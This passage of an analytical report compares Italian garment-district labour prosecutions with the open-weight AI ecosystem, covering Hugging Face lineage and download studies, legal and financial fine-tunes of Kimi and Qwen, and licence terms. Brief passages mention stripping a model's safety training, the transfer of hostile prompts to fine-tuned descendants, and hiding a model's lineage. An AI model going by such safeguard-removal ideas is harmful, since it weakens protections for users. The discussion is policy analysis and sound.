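Loro Piana, unlike Alviero Martini, had audited its supplier. That supplier had four office staff and no production department. It passed the orders to a smaller manufacturer, which had made the jackets itself until 2021, then cut its workforce and sent the work to Chinese-run workshops to keep the customer. Bernasconi quotes the court as finding that the audit reports contained nothing about production. The court judged the checks more formal than real. An audit that covers only the first supplier can be accurate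 and still miss the workshops where the clothes are made.

### Results and developments to late 2026

The Milan prosecutors reported totals of 62,000 regularised jobs, €1.07 billion in recovered VAT and €117 million in social security contributions to the Senate committee. These totals cover logistics, private security and delivery as well as fashion, so they do not show how much the fashion cases achieved. Storari said that none of the companies had failed as a result, and that some of their competitors had told him anonymously that their own sales rose once the undercutting stopped. He also admitted that his office lacked the means to check, some years later, whether the improvements had lasted.

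Critics, including the labour lawyer Pietro Ichino, object to what they see as a creative use of the law. Storari accepts that the procedure offers companies fewer guarantees than a prosecution, but says it can be over in six months and carries no penalty. He also points out that companies never appeal. This is weak evidence that the orders are sound, because a luxury brand may well prefer a quick settlement to a long public fight.

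In December 2025 the prosecutors asked 13 more brands, including Gucci, Prada and Versace, for documents, according to L'Indipendente's *Caporalato nella moda* (2025). By March 2026 they were investigating two more fashion companies directly. L'Indipendente's *Altre due grandi aziende della moda italiana sono indagate per caporalato* (2026) mentions written operating instructions and frequent contact with a workshop. This evidence suggests that the companies may have known about the conditions there, which would go beyond negligence.

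Studer (2026) says that Giorgia Meloni's government plans to shield the fashion houses, and that Storari has turned to Chanel, Bulgari and seven others, in *Regierung Meloni plant Schutzschirm für Mailänder Modemafia*, an article in a Swiss trade union newspaper.

Prato's prosecutors now use this method too. On 6 November 2026, at their request, a court in Florence placed the clothing companies Dixie and Patrizia Pepe under administration for a year. Il Post's *Le aziende di abbigliamento Dixie e Patrizia Pepe sono state messe in amministrazione giudiziaria* (2026) reports that this was their second such request and that, unlike prosecutors in Milan, they rely mostly on complaints from unions. The contractors in this case were Albanian and most of the workers Albanian or Bangladeshi, so the problem is not limited to Chinese-run firms. Palumbo's *Sfruttamento in filiera moda, 2 aziende in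 amministrazione giudiziaria* (2026) reports that shell companies had again obscured who was doing the work. Eighteen workers cooperated with the investigation, and the prosecutors asked for residence permits for them. Without that protection, undocumented workers take a large risk by talking to the police.

### Premises and orders

The inspection programme worked best against faults in the buildings themselves. A company can change its name quickly, but its workshop still needs a room with power and space for machines, and an inspector can return to that room. Blitz Quotidiano's *Prato, sequestrata fabbrica-labirinto con 82 dormitori* describes a building, owned by an Italian woman, where ten firms worked next to 82 sleeping rooms. Closing one firm would have left the rooms ready for the next tenant, so the authorities seized the whole building.

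Hours and wages are much easier to hide. The owner of the workshop that sewed for Loro Piana had told his staff to run or hide if strangers came, and during the police visit two women locked themselves in a goods lift shaft. Investigators could still use electricity readings from the premises to show that work in the supply chain went on at night and on public holidays. But that took a criminal investigation, which no inspectorate could repeat at thousands of firms.

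The brands were a more lasting target for the courts than the workshops. The workshop's latest company was about a year old when the police arrived, whereas the suppliers above it had dealt with Loro Piana for some 20 years. A brand has to keep ordering jackets to keep selling them, and it can refuse to order from anyone who will not show where the sewing is done. Loro Piana ended its supplier's contract eight days after the police visit. The court thought this was far too late, but it shows how quickly a brand can act when it wants to.

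The prosecutors can also use those orders to impose something like the wage floor that unions and trade associations once upheld in the Italian districts. Storari says his office's role is to set the minimum that a company must pay and leave the rest to the unions. But this floor applies only where the orders do. A workshop that sells unlabelled clothes to several small wholesalers has no large customer for a court to supervise, so inspection remains the main check on such firms.

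The parallel with AI is limited here because a brand buys from its subcontractors repeatedly and can attach conditions to each order, while the developer of an open-weight model releases its weights only once.

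## Hugging Face: who adapts open models and how concentrated the work is

The Hugging Face Hub, the main host for open-weight AI models, is the nearest thing to a register of who does what with them. In March, the company that runs it reported 13 million users and more than two million models (Hugging Face, 2026). Two large studies from 2025 used the Hub's records, one to trace which models descend from which and the other to measure whose versions people download.

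### Family trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of all 1.86 million models on the Hub and linked derivatives to their parent models. The links come from tags that uploaders can add. Someone who publishes a fine-tuned model can tag the model they started from, and similar tags identify merges, adapters (add-ons such as LoRA) and quantized, or compressed, copies.

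Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that these parent tags are optional and that no mechanism verifies them. They tried to infer a model's parent from the probabilities that models assign to selected pieces of text. In small experimental families of models, they identified the right parent 74% of the time when they had the fine-tuning examples, which an outsider seldom has. A person who wants to hide a model's origin can therefore usually do so by leaving the tag out.

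Other gaps involve no concealment. Laufer and colleagues count two sizes of the same Qwen model as separate families because Alibaba published each as a base model. The trees therefore understate how much of the Hub descends from the same few developers.

The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, a language model, is fairly small, with 147 models including the original. Of the 18 derived directly from IBM's model, 13 are quantized copies and five are fine-tuned versions. The other 128 derivatives all descend from two of those fine-tuned versions, split very unevenly between them. The whole tree spans five generations.

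Laufer and colleagues' counts imply that only about a fifth of fine-tuned models with a recorded parent also have a recorded grandparent (40,922 out of 191,072). Most people apparently start from a base model and stop after one step, although a few lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

Laufer and colleagues also borrowed a test from genetics. They scored how similar pairs of related models were in their metadata, the text the Hub stores to describe things such as a model's licence, languages, task and software. If every new model picked up its own random changes, a child would differ from its parent by one set of changes but from a sibling by two, its own and the sibling's, so siblings should be less alike than parent and child.

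They found the opposite, which means the changes tend to go in the same direction. Suppose a base model lists 20 languages, and two people fine-tune it independently. Both of the new models list only English and carry the tags added by the training software, so they differ from the base model in the same ways.

This test compares models' descriptions, not their weights, so it cannot show that sibling models behave alike. Some of the resemblance probably comes from shared software, since about 30% of derivatives have a model card (the page that describes a model to its users) containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Still, one would expect this result if thousands of people were responding to the same demand with the same tools, whether or not they knew of one another.

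### Whose versions people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counts downloads, whereas a family tree gives a model that nobody uses the same weight as one with a million users. The team, four of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's complete weekly logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which reduced the list to 851,000 models but kept 97.6% of all downloads, about 2.2 billion. Paid annotators recorded further details for the 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week.

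The way Longpre and colleagues counted downloads affects their results. They counted a user's repeated downloads only once a day. For most figures, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, because old software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses. For example, one popular program for running language models automatically fetches a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test their code.

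The remaining choice is whom to credit for a download. If someone downloads a compressed DeepSeek model from a volunteer's account, the download could count for the volunteer or for DeepSeek. Longpre and colleagues used both methods in different parts of the paper.

A later revision of *Economies of Open Intelligence* tests the one-year rule against two alternatives. With a six-month limit, the trends are the same but sharper. With no limit, models from before 2023 take up much of the recent figures.

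Among the heavily downloaded models that the annotators examined, the share of downloads by type of publisher changed as follows.

| Publisher | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

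Companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% to 37%, while the share of individuals with no declared affiliation rose from about 17% to 39%. Most of this shift happened by 2023, after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. Image models of that type rose from under 1% of downloads to 20% within about a year, as thousands of people trained add-ons for particular artistic styles. The individuals' share has barely changed since 2024. Companies' share fell further in 2025, matched by gains for online communities, a category that includes volunteer teams.

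Some of the most popular publishers are redistributors. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together had over 22% of downloads of models that appeared between August 2024 and August 2025. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, more than the official accounts of DeepSeek and Qwen combined.

People need redistributors because the biggest models are too large for most people's computers. The average downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters (individual weights) in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, while the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of users can run very large models as they are, and the rest need someone to shrink them first. Quantized (compressed) models' share of downloads rose from 1.1% to 12.2% over the same two years.

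### How concentrated the downloads are

Longpre and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of participants' squared market shares. If four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of downloads, the HHI is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same concentration, which is about 3.3 in this example.

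If a hundred hobbyists, each with 0.1% of downloads, replaced the smallest developer, the number of participants would rise from four to 103. The index would fall only to 0.29, because small shares, once squared, add almost nothing to it. The HHI is therefore a good guide to how dominant the leaders are, but not to how many people are taking part.

Longpre and colleagues give starting HHI values for 2021 of around 0.3 and 0.6, one for developers and one for countries. The 0.6 must be the figure for countries, although their sentence suggests it is for developers. The United States alone had over 60% of downloads, and squaring that share gives more than 0.36, so the HHI for countries can't have been 0.3. The Hub's HHI for developers therefore started at about 0.3, much like that of the market in the example. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads at the time.

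The index then fell, most steeply in early 2024, and started rising again in 2025. The paper only plots the later values, but its list of the ten leading accounts allows a rough estimate. For models that appeared between August 2024 and August 2025, the HHI comes to about 0.05, the same as if about 20 accounts had equal shares. That is far below 0.3, yet the ten accounts still had 53% of the downloads. Crediting base developers for repackaged copies could raise or lower the estimate, because it would split up lmstudio-community's large share but increase the shares of DeepSeek, Qwen and others.

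DeepSeek and Qwen were the main reason for the rise in 2025. Their own accounts received 14% of downloads in the most recent year, and Chinese organisations received 17.1%, overtaking American ones at 15.8%. Longpre and colleagues suggest a cycle in which downloads spread among many newcomers when a new technology arrives, then concentrate again among the leaders of the next technology. This is closer to a conjecture than a finding, because the record covers only one full cycle.

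The concentration appears to have continued in the 2026 figures. Hugging Face's spring review put Chinese models at 41% of downloads, though it probably used a different method from the earlier figures. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks about 1,500 of the main open language models, counts 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models to date and 723 million of American ones. Qwen accounts for nearly a billion of the Chinese total.

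Derivatives are concentrated too. By August 2026, the Hub had 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, or roughly 40,000 in seven months. The third most common source was Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune versions of other developers' models, including Qwen.

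Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* compares that figure with Hugging Face's lower count and notes that Alibaba runs its own platform, ModelScope. Derivatives hosted there may explain part of the difference.

Most uploads get few downloads. theCUBE Research reports, again from Hugging Face's August figures, that 1.5% of the Hub's 2.96 million repositories (each the page and files for one model) accounted for 99.2% of downloads. But 1.5% is still about 44,000 repositories, so this figure alone does not show that a handful of suppliers dominate.

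The claim that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads is probably wrong. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* makes it, and Hugging Face's spring review has a similar one. The source appears to be a sample by Longpre and colleagues that had 49.6% of downloads. They took the top 200 models in each of 265 weeks, and because the list kept changing, the sample contained 2,875 models.

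### What a download can show

Downloads are a reasonable guide to which models interest people and how that changes over time, but a poor guide to how much a model is used. A company that downloads Qwen once and builds it into a service with a million customers adds one to the count, while a hobbyist who downloads the same model every day for a week adds seven. The count leaves out people who pay Alibaba to run the model for them, or who get it from ModelScope or a friend.

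Much of the download traffic comes from software that fetches models automatically. In Laufer and colleagues' snapshot, the most downloaded model on the Hub was a small one for detecting explicit images, which presumably runs inside other people's software. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a partly automated news summary, reports that no model released in 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded by August. Automatic downloads of older models would produce that result.

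Download totals from different sources are hardly comparable. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that people had downloaded its models more than three billion times in six months, which is more than Longpre and colleagues counted for the whole Hub in five years. Some of the difference must be real growth, but much of it is probably because Longpre and colleagues counted only one download per user per day. The Next Web also found that Alibaba's number was about a third higher than Hugging Face's own.

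The Open Source Initiative estimates that open models account for 20% of the text that AI services process but only 4% of revenue. The first version of Longpre and colleagues' paper described download shares as market power. The revision sensibly replaces that phrase with "usage share" in most places and warns against treating the figures as commercial value.

The download history includes only models that were still public when Longpre and colleagues collected it. If the host had already removed a model for breaking its rules, or the uploader had withdrawn it, all its earlier downloads are missing. The study therefore records ordinary customisation better than the kind that regulators worry about.

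### How far the Hub resembles a district

The Hub most resembles a district in its flexibility and variety. A base model is versatile equipment, since the same weights can be adapted into a translator, a medical assistant or a writer of fan fiction. Laufer and colleagues found that 23% of derivatives have a different task from their parent, and that derivatives usually list far fewer languages than base models, which is a sign of specialisation. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* similarly describes Qwen as a general component that people reuse in many settings.

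The derivatives are less varied than their number suggests, however. Of the 18 models derived directly from IBM's Granite model, 13 were compressed copies of one product. Models derived from the same parent also resemble each other, which suggests that many customisers make similar changes, at least to how they describe their models.

The Hub also has a division of labour. Base developers train models, other people fine-tune them, and redistributors convert the results, much as different Prato firms spun, wove and dyed. But the chain is shorter than in Prato, where a length of cloth routinely went through five or six firms. The revised *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that only about 7% of downloads went to models that had been adapted two or more times.

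Nobody coordinates the chain, either. In Prato, the *impannatore* took an order and chose a spinner and a weaver to fill it. On the Hub, a redistributor converts a popular model without asking its maker, who may never learn who uses the result. Strangers can therefore build on each other's work without negotiating, but no one can easily bring several specialists together to meet an unusual request. People may arrange such work on private channels, but the Hub's records would not show it.

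Independence is harder to judge because so many of the participants are not firms. The unaffiliated users who publish nearly two-fifths of what people download include hobbyists, students and presumably some professionals working under their own names. They have no employees to pay and often no customers, so in one sense they are more independent than a Prato weaver, because no buyer can ruin them by withdrawing an order. But Piore and Sabel's theory is about people who earn a living from their trade and must choose whether to compete on skill or on low wages. A student who fine-tunes models at weekends doesn't have to make that choice and can stop at any time.

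Customisers can change suppliers. Qwen now has 4.7 times as many derivatives on the Hub as Llama, the Meta model family that many earlier projects used. Switching takes some work because an adapter trained for one base model will not normally fit another, but customisers can reuse their training data and know-how. They still depend, however, on the small group of developers that can afford to train a good base model.

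Anyone can download a finished model and inspect, copy or extend it. Dyers in Prato would not have allowed this with their recipes. New ideas also spread through papers, and Hugging Face notes that the most popular papers on its site come largely from Chinese organisations such as ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and Qwen.

Explanations of how a model was made tend to get lost as others adapt it. A parent model's card is about twice as long as its child's, according to Laufer and colleagues. The share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A newcomer can get a working model without learning how anyone made it. Marshall's "industrial atmosphere" referred mostly to know-how that can't be recorded in a file.

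There is much less evidence of a community that could discipline its members. Laufer and colleagues cite a separate study of contributors' conversations as a sign of a lively community, and the owner of a well-known account does have a reputation to protect. But cooperation on the Hub leaves little record beyond the shared files, which are weak evidence of it because people can use one another's models without communicating. Even naming the model one started from is voluntary and unverified. In Prato, other firms could refuse to work with a dyer who copied a customer's colours, but a fine-tuner who offends everybody on the Hub can still download the next Qwen model.

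Shared institutions are weaker than they look. The Hub gives small participants free hosting, common software and an audience, which they could not provide for themselves. But Hugging Face is a company whose users have no vote on its rules or its sale, so by the standard of the Italian artisans' associations it is a supplier rather than a shared institution. Volunteer teams that maintain open tools are closer to the Italian model, though each serves only its own tool's users.

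The records show no sign of the limit on harmful competition that Piore and Sabel considered essential. Here, harmful competition might mean publishing a model with its safety training removed because that version attracts more downloads, rather than paying low wages. Hosts can ban this and developers can forbid it in a licence, but nothing in either study suggests that the customisers have agreed among themselves not to do it.

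### Mass production with a fringe of customisers?

If the community is so weak, it may be better to describe the Hub as mass production with a fringe of small modifiers. A few large organisations spend heavily to make a standard product, which people copy in huge numbers. Thousands of others make minor alterations, much as garages fit new wheels and exhausts to factory-built cars. On this reading, the redistributors are dealers rather than artisans. The decline in companies' share of downloads is also partly an illusion, because when a volunteer republishes a company's model, downloads of that copy don't count towards the company's share.

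An admirer of industrial districts could reply that a base model is closer to a machine than to a finished product. A weaver is still an artisan even if only a few companies make looms. If the comparison holds, the concentration of base developers matters no more to the question than the concentration of loom makers did in Prato.

This reply has some force, but a loom leaves the design of the cloth to the weaver, whereas a base model already contains most of what its derivatives can do, including its command of languages, its general knowledge and its tendency to refuse certain requests. Derivatives also inherit weaknesses. Ogawa and colleagues cite research in which hostile prompts designed against a base model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed against unrelated models. The Open Source Initiative argues more generally that when a developer withholds its data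 and code, its decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

The best evidence against the mass-production reading comes from Longpre and colleagues' other way of assigning credit, which traces each download back to the original base model. By this method, the share of downloads credited to developers outside the top 20 still grew from about 20% to over 50%. If a few manufacturers were behind almost everything, this method should have revealed them. But it relies on people declaring a model's parent. A derivative with no recorded parent counts as an original work by whoever uploaded it, so every missing tag makes the group outside the top 20 look bigger and more independent. Nobody has yet measured at this scale how much of that 50% is independent, which is the main thing one would need to know to settle the argument.

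Flexible specialization probably describes image generation better than language models. In image generation, many small publishers produce distinct styles that users can combine with a common base, and these publishers contributed a lot to the drop in concentration after 2022. This is fairly close to flexible specialization, though without the institutions. The publishers still depend on the original developers, since the model with the most direct derivatives in Laufer and colleagues' data was FLUX.1-dev, a single company's image generator. Language models are closer to mass production with a fringe of small producers, because Qwen, DeepSeek and Google supply the bases and a few accounts do most of the repackaging.

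Customisers depend on base developers as a group, though, rather than on any one of them. If one developer adds an unpopular safeguard, its customisers have a reason to switch, as many have already switched from Llama to Qwen. If all the leading developers left the same dangerous material out of their training data, most new derivatives would start without it, however many people were making them.

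## Firms that sell fine-tuned models, and the licences they work under

The Hub's records leave out much of the commercial work on open models, because a company that sells access to a fine-tuned model has little reason to publish the weights. Such companies are a fairer test of Piore and Sabel's theory than students and hobbyists, because they depend on the work for their income. They also have revenue, lawyers and a known address, so developers should find it easier to enforce a licence against them than against other customisers.

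### A legal model built on Kimi

In July 2026 the Financial Times asked whether cheap specialised models could threaten the largest AI companies. *Small but mighty* (2026), a summary of the article by the law firm CMS, describes its main example, a version of Kimi K2.6 that was adapted for legal work and matched a frontier model at an eleventh of the cost. Kimi is a family of open-weight models from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CMS took the eleventh as a share of the cost of training a frontier model, but in the original experiment it refers to the cost of running the finished model.

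Fireworks AI, which rents out computing for training and running open models, ran that experiment with Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms. They used 100 tasks from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). In each task, the model gets a client's documents and a short instruction like one a partner might give, and must produce a document such as a memo or a marked-up contract. The model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion that experts wrote for that task.

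Fireworks AI had Kimi attempt LAB tasks, kept the attempts that met the criteria, and trained the model on those, so nobody had to write example answers. The tuned model passed 15 of 100 tasks, up from 11 before training. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, passed 14. Running the 100 tasks cost $84 with the tuned Kimi and $954 with Opus.

This result is better evidence for Kimi than for fine-tuning. Unaltered Kimi cost $75, Opus cost nearly 13 times as much, and the training made Kimi slightly more expensive to run. The gain of four passes in a hundred is also small enough that it could be due to chance. Fireworks got 18 passes for $368 without any training by having another open model, GLM 5.1, query Opus for advice when it was uncertain. GLM did this less than once per task on average.

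Harvey went much further in August 2026 with Tenet, a model built on the newer Kimi K3. According to Harvey, it used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempted each task several times, another model graded the attempts, and the training strengthened whatever had scored well. The training changed K3 through a LoRA add-on and used about 1,750 legal tasks drawn from synthetic, public and expert-written material. Harvey used no customer data because its customers' documents are mostly confidential.

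The hard part was making realistic substitutes for those documents. Gabe Pereyra, Harvey's president, explains the method in Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*. A lawyer first lists faults, such as a missing contract or two agreements that contradict each other. An AI model then generates the file of company documents containing those faults, and outside suppliers make the contracts look real. Because the faults are known in advance, Harvey can check whether the model in training finds them.

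The training used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months. Harvey gives no price, but if the chips ran continuously and each rented for an assumed $5 an hour, the computing cost about $1.1 million, excluding data and staff.

Fireworks AI reports a pass rate of 19.7% on LAB for Tenet, compared with 10.8% for unaltered K3, at nearly the same cost per task ($5.92 against $5.62). On a separate set of contract tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.3% to 11.3%, but that set has only 50 tasks, so the gain amounts to about one task.

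Another of the reported gains came only partly from training. On the data company Mercor's test of corporate-law work, Fireworks compares Tenet's 74.0% with K3's 58.8%. But Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness, the software that gives a model its files and tools, and reports in an appendix that unaltered K3 scores 67.5% in the same harness. The harness therefore accounts for more than half the improvement, and training added about 6.5 points.

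### Coding and finance

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched its model Composer 2 in March 2026. It built the model by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on Fireworks' machines. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports a Cursor vice-president's estimate that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model. If that is right, Cursor's own training took about three times as much computing as Moonshot's, far more than a small firm would use for a minor alteration. With so much added training, it is hard to say how much of Composer 2's skill came from Kimi.

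The Financial Times' other example came from Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund. Its AI research unit worked with Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a fine-tuning service, to adapt Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to six kinds of financial judgement taken from investors' daily work. African Tech Roundup reports that the adapted model averaged 84.7% accuracy, against 78.2% for the best frontier model, at about a fourteenth of the cost. CMS reports the same result as almost 30% fewer errors, since the error rates were 15.3% and 21.8%.

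Bridgewater manages money and does not sell software. It is a customer that built its own tool, adding knowledge its own staff held. CMS wonders whether employees will keep helping to train such tools if they suspect the tools will replace them.

### Why the advantage is cheap and may not last

A specialist firm pays only for the last stage of training. Moonshot had already paid to give K3 its command of English, its reasoning and a good deal of law, and Harvey used 1,750 tasks to train it to apply them in the way a law firm wants. Skilled staff have also become easier to find. Pereyra says that in Harvey's early years a company had to build its own systems for training and running models, and the large labs were offering more than $100 million to the few people who could do that. A company can now rent those systems, so it can hire from a much larger pool of people.

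Pereyra also says that fine-tuning used to be a waste of effort, because the next base model would soon match what a specialist had achieved. He thinks this has changed now that open models are so strong. But a strong base model only raises everyone's starting point, and the next model may still erase the specialist's lead.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 for Legal Work* (2026) cites an outside test on LAB in which K3 passed 26.7% of tasks and K2.6 passed none. The testers used a different harness and grading method from Fireworks, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Moving to the new base model added almost 27 points in the outside test, while fine-tuning K2.6 added four in Fireworks's. K3's weights were on Hugging Face by the end of the month in which the Financial Times praised the tuned K2.6.

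Tenet's base model, K3, was also succeeded quickly. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, less than three months after Harvey announced Tenet. Harvey trained its add-on for K3 and would probably have to retrain it for the new weights, but it can reuse the practice tasks, grading criteria and experience. The main cost of changing base models is therefore another training run, which a company of Harvey's size can afford but a firm of six people may not be able to.

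A specialist's lead lasts longest when it rests on knowledge that no base developer can get. CMS makes this argument about Bridgewater, and Pereyra makes a similar one about law, where he expects the valuable data to be law firms' private files. If they are right, the lasting advantage belongs to the customer, and the software company mainly helps. Harvey even erodes its own lead faster by publishing much of its benchmark and sharing data with the large labs. Pereyra accepts this because Harvey also sells those labs' models, so better models improve its product.

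### Whom these firms buy from

Harvey looks more like Prato's *impannatore* than anyone visible on the Hub. It has the customers, knows what they want and places each part of the work with a specialist:

- Fireworks trained Tenet.
- Baseten helped to adapt Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to the checks that a buyer's lawyers make before a takeover. The share of criteria it met rose from 46.1% to 60.1%.
- Applied Compute trained another GLM-5.2 to pull facts out of as many as 10,000 documents at once, for about a tenth of the strongest rivals' cost per answer.
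- Engram trained a much smaller Qwen model to learn its way around a law firm's past cases.
- Mercor and Snorkel supplied expert data.

Pereyra's reason for using several training companies is that each is betting on a different technique and Harvey learns something from each. The same reasoning would have made sense in Prato. The training companies have other customers; Fireworks, for example, has worked for Cursor. Harvey, in turn, has worked with base models from at least four developers: Moonshot, Z.AI, Alibaba and Nvidia. Some firms in the same trade also help each other. Crosby, another legal AI company, gave Harvey unpublished test results and let it publish them, and outsiders regularly submit corrections to LAB.

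These firms trade with one another as well as buying from upstream suppliers, and they meet several of the criteria for an industrial district, such as a division of labour and know-how that moves between firms. They do not seem to have a shared body that limits how they compete, and they depend on a handful of base developers, as customisers on the Hub do.

Adapting K3 well took a software company, a computing company and suppliers of expert data, so adapting very large models may be beyond most people working alone. But each of those suppliers knows its customer. Fireworks could refuse a job meant to teach a model about nerve agents, much as OpenAI can refuse one on its own service. A commercial district of this kind therefore adds firms that could refuse a harmful job, but only if they check what their customers are training.

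### What formal models predict

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a base developer and a specialist as players in a game. Laufer and Kleinberg, who helped trace the Hub's family trees, wrote it with Hoda Heidari. The developer chooses how capable and how safe to make a general model, and the specialist then improves it for one trade. Each pays for its own improvements, and they agree in advance how to split the revenue, which depends on the model's capability and safety. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for the specialist, the developer or both.

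A low minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can leave the final product less safe than no rule, because the developer can do less itself, knowing that the specialist must meet the standard. Well-chosen minimums for both firms can make both better off, because each can count on the other to do its part.

The result is a warning against regulating only the specialists, and gives some support to keeping duties on developers. But every player in the game earns more from a safer product and none profits by removing a safeguard, so the game cannot predict how well a developer's safeguards would survive someone who does. The assumption of shared revenue also fits some open models much better than others. Someone who downloads a Qwen model under a permissive licence, for example, has no revenue-sharing agreement with Alibaba.

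*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* is about prices and quality, not safety. It considers one provider that charges two competing specialist firms for fine-tuning on its machines. Encouraging the specialists to compete on price helps consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, whereas subsidies for computing help only when those costs are low. Encouraging competition on quality always helps consumers, but it moves profit from the specialists to the provider. This setup fits a hosted service such as OpenAI's better than it fits a firm that can take a downloaded model to any of several computing companies.

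*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), by Fasheng Xu and colleagues, models how open an established developer chooses to be when it knows that a new rival will learn from whatever it reveals. Early users also make later fine-tuning cheaper, which helps the established developer keep its lead. The developer prefers to be more open when that effect is either weak or very strong. When the effect is moderate, it reveals less to slow the rival down. A law that forces openness can therefore reduce investment and leave everyone worse off. The model leaves out misuse, so its conclusions about openness cover only the commercial side.

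### What the licences require

Licence terms vary widely. Qwen3-235B, which Bridgewater used, has a standard permissive licence, Apache 2.0. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, and Moonshot has changed its terms between generations of Kimi.

| | Apache 2.0 | Recent Llama models | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use | No rules | A policy that bans uses such as weapons and crime | No separate policy | Use must be lawful |
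| Naming | Keep existing notices | Display "Built with Llama"; names of derivatives must begin with "Llama" | Display "Kimi K2" above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Same thresholds, for "Kimi K3" |
| Size limit | None | Separate licence for companies that had over 700 million monthly users when the model came out | None | Separate agreement for model hosts with over $20 million in yearly revenue |
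| Passing it on | Include the licence and mark changes; a derivative may add other terms | Include the licence | Include the notice | Include the notice; payment and naming terms cover derivatives |

Only Llama's terms are meant to control what people do with the model. Since version 3.2, Meta's policy has also banned the deliberate removal of safety measures. The K3 licence, which Moonshot AI publishes with the weights, contains no such restrictions. A firm may strip out K3's safety training and sell the result without breaching the licence, provided it obeys the law and meets the commercial terms.

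Those commercial terms are much stricter than the ones for Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released under a standard permissive licence with only the naming duty added. Under the K3 licence, a company that offers the model as a service needs a separate agreement once it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. "Service" includes fine-tuning as well as running the model, if customers have real control over the inputs or the training data.

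A company that uses K3 only for its own work doesn't have to pay, so a hedge fund could adapt it for its own analysts without paying. Anyone who uses the model through one of Moonshot's certified partners is also exempt. Harvey's ordinary product probably falls outside the clause anyway, because the clause excludes software that builds the model into specific features. But Harvey also wants to let law firms train their own models, and if it offered that on K3 without a certified partner, it might count as a host.

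### Licence drift

Licence terms can bind later users only if they stay attached to the weights. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models on the Hugging Face Hub and found that licences tend to change from restrictive commercial terms to permissive or copyleft ones. Copyleft terms let people reuse a work if they share the result on the same terms. These changes often break the parent licence's conditions.

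Many uploaders are not selling anything, so they lack the reason a specialist has to restrict a model it has spent money on. Suppose a student fine-tunes a Llama model and picks Apache 2.0 on the upload form because it is the licence they know. A start-up that later finds the model sees none of Meta's terms on weapons, naming or user limits. The student had no right to waive those terms, so the start-up may be in breach of a licence it has never seen.

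Meta's position against that start-up is weaker than it looks, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, the licence is a contract that binds only those who accepted it, and the start-up did not accept any terms from Meta.

Laufer and colleagues worked from the licence labels on model pages, so some of the drift may be careless labelling, or uploaders describing only their own add-ons. The effect on a later user is much the same. The drift doesn't require a long chain of fine-tunes or a community of specialists. A single wrong label at the first step is enough, and most recorded fine-tunes stop after one step. This makes the drift closer to failure through copying than to failure through a district of specialist firms.

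### Composer 2 and the value of a contract

Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi, the Moonshot model it was built on, and confirmed the origin only after users noticed references to Kimi and asked. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5, like the one for K2, requires the model's name to appear on a product once monthly revenue passes $20 million. Cursor had announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion in November 2025, or over $80 million a month, so on a plain reading of the licence, Composer 2 should have carried the Kimi name.

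Moonshot did not object. In a public reply quoted by Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, the company congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement, made through Fireworks, as "an authorized commercial partnership". A private agreement can replace a licence's standard terms, but Moonshot did not say whether this one had waived the naming requirement. Cursor suffered some embarrassment after outsiders discovered the omission, but this was not enforcement, since Moonshot sided with Cursor.

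A developer often has little to gain from enforcing its licence. Suing a successful customiser would deter others, and a company that releases weights to win users may want adoption more than credit. Breaches can also be hard to detect. Leftover references to Kimi revealed what Composer 2 was built on, but a more careful company would have removed them.

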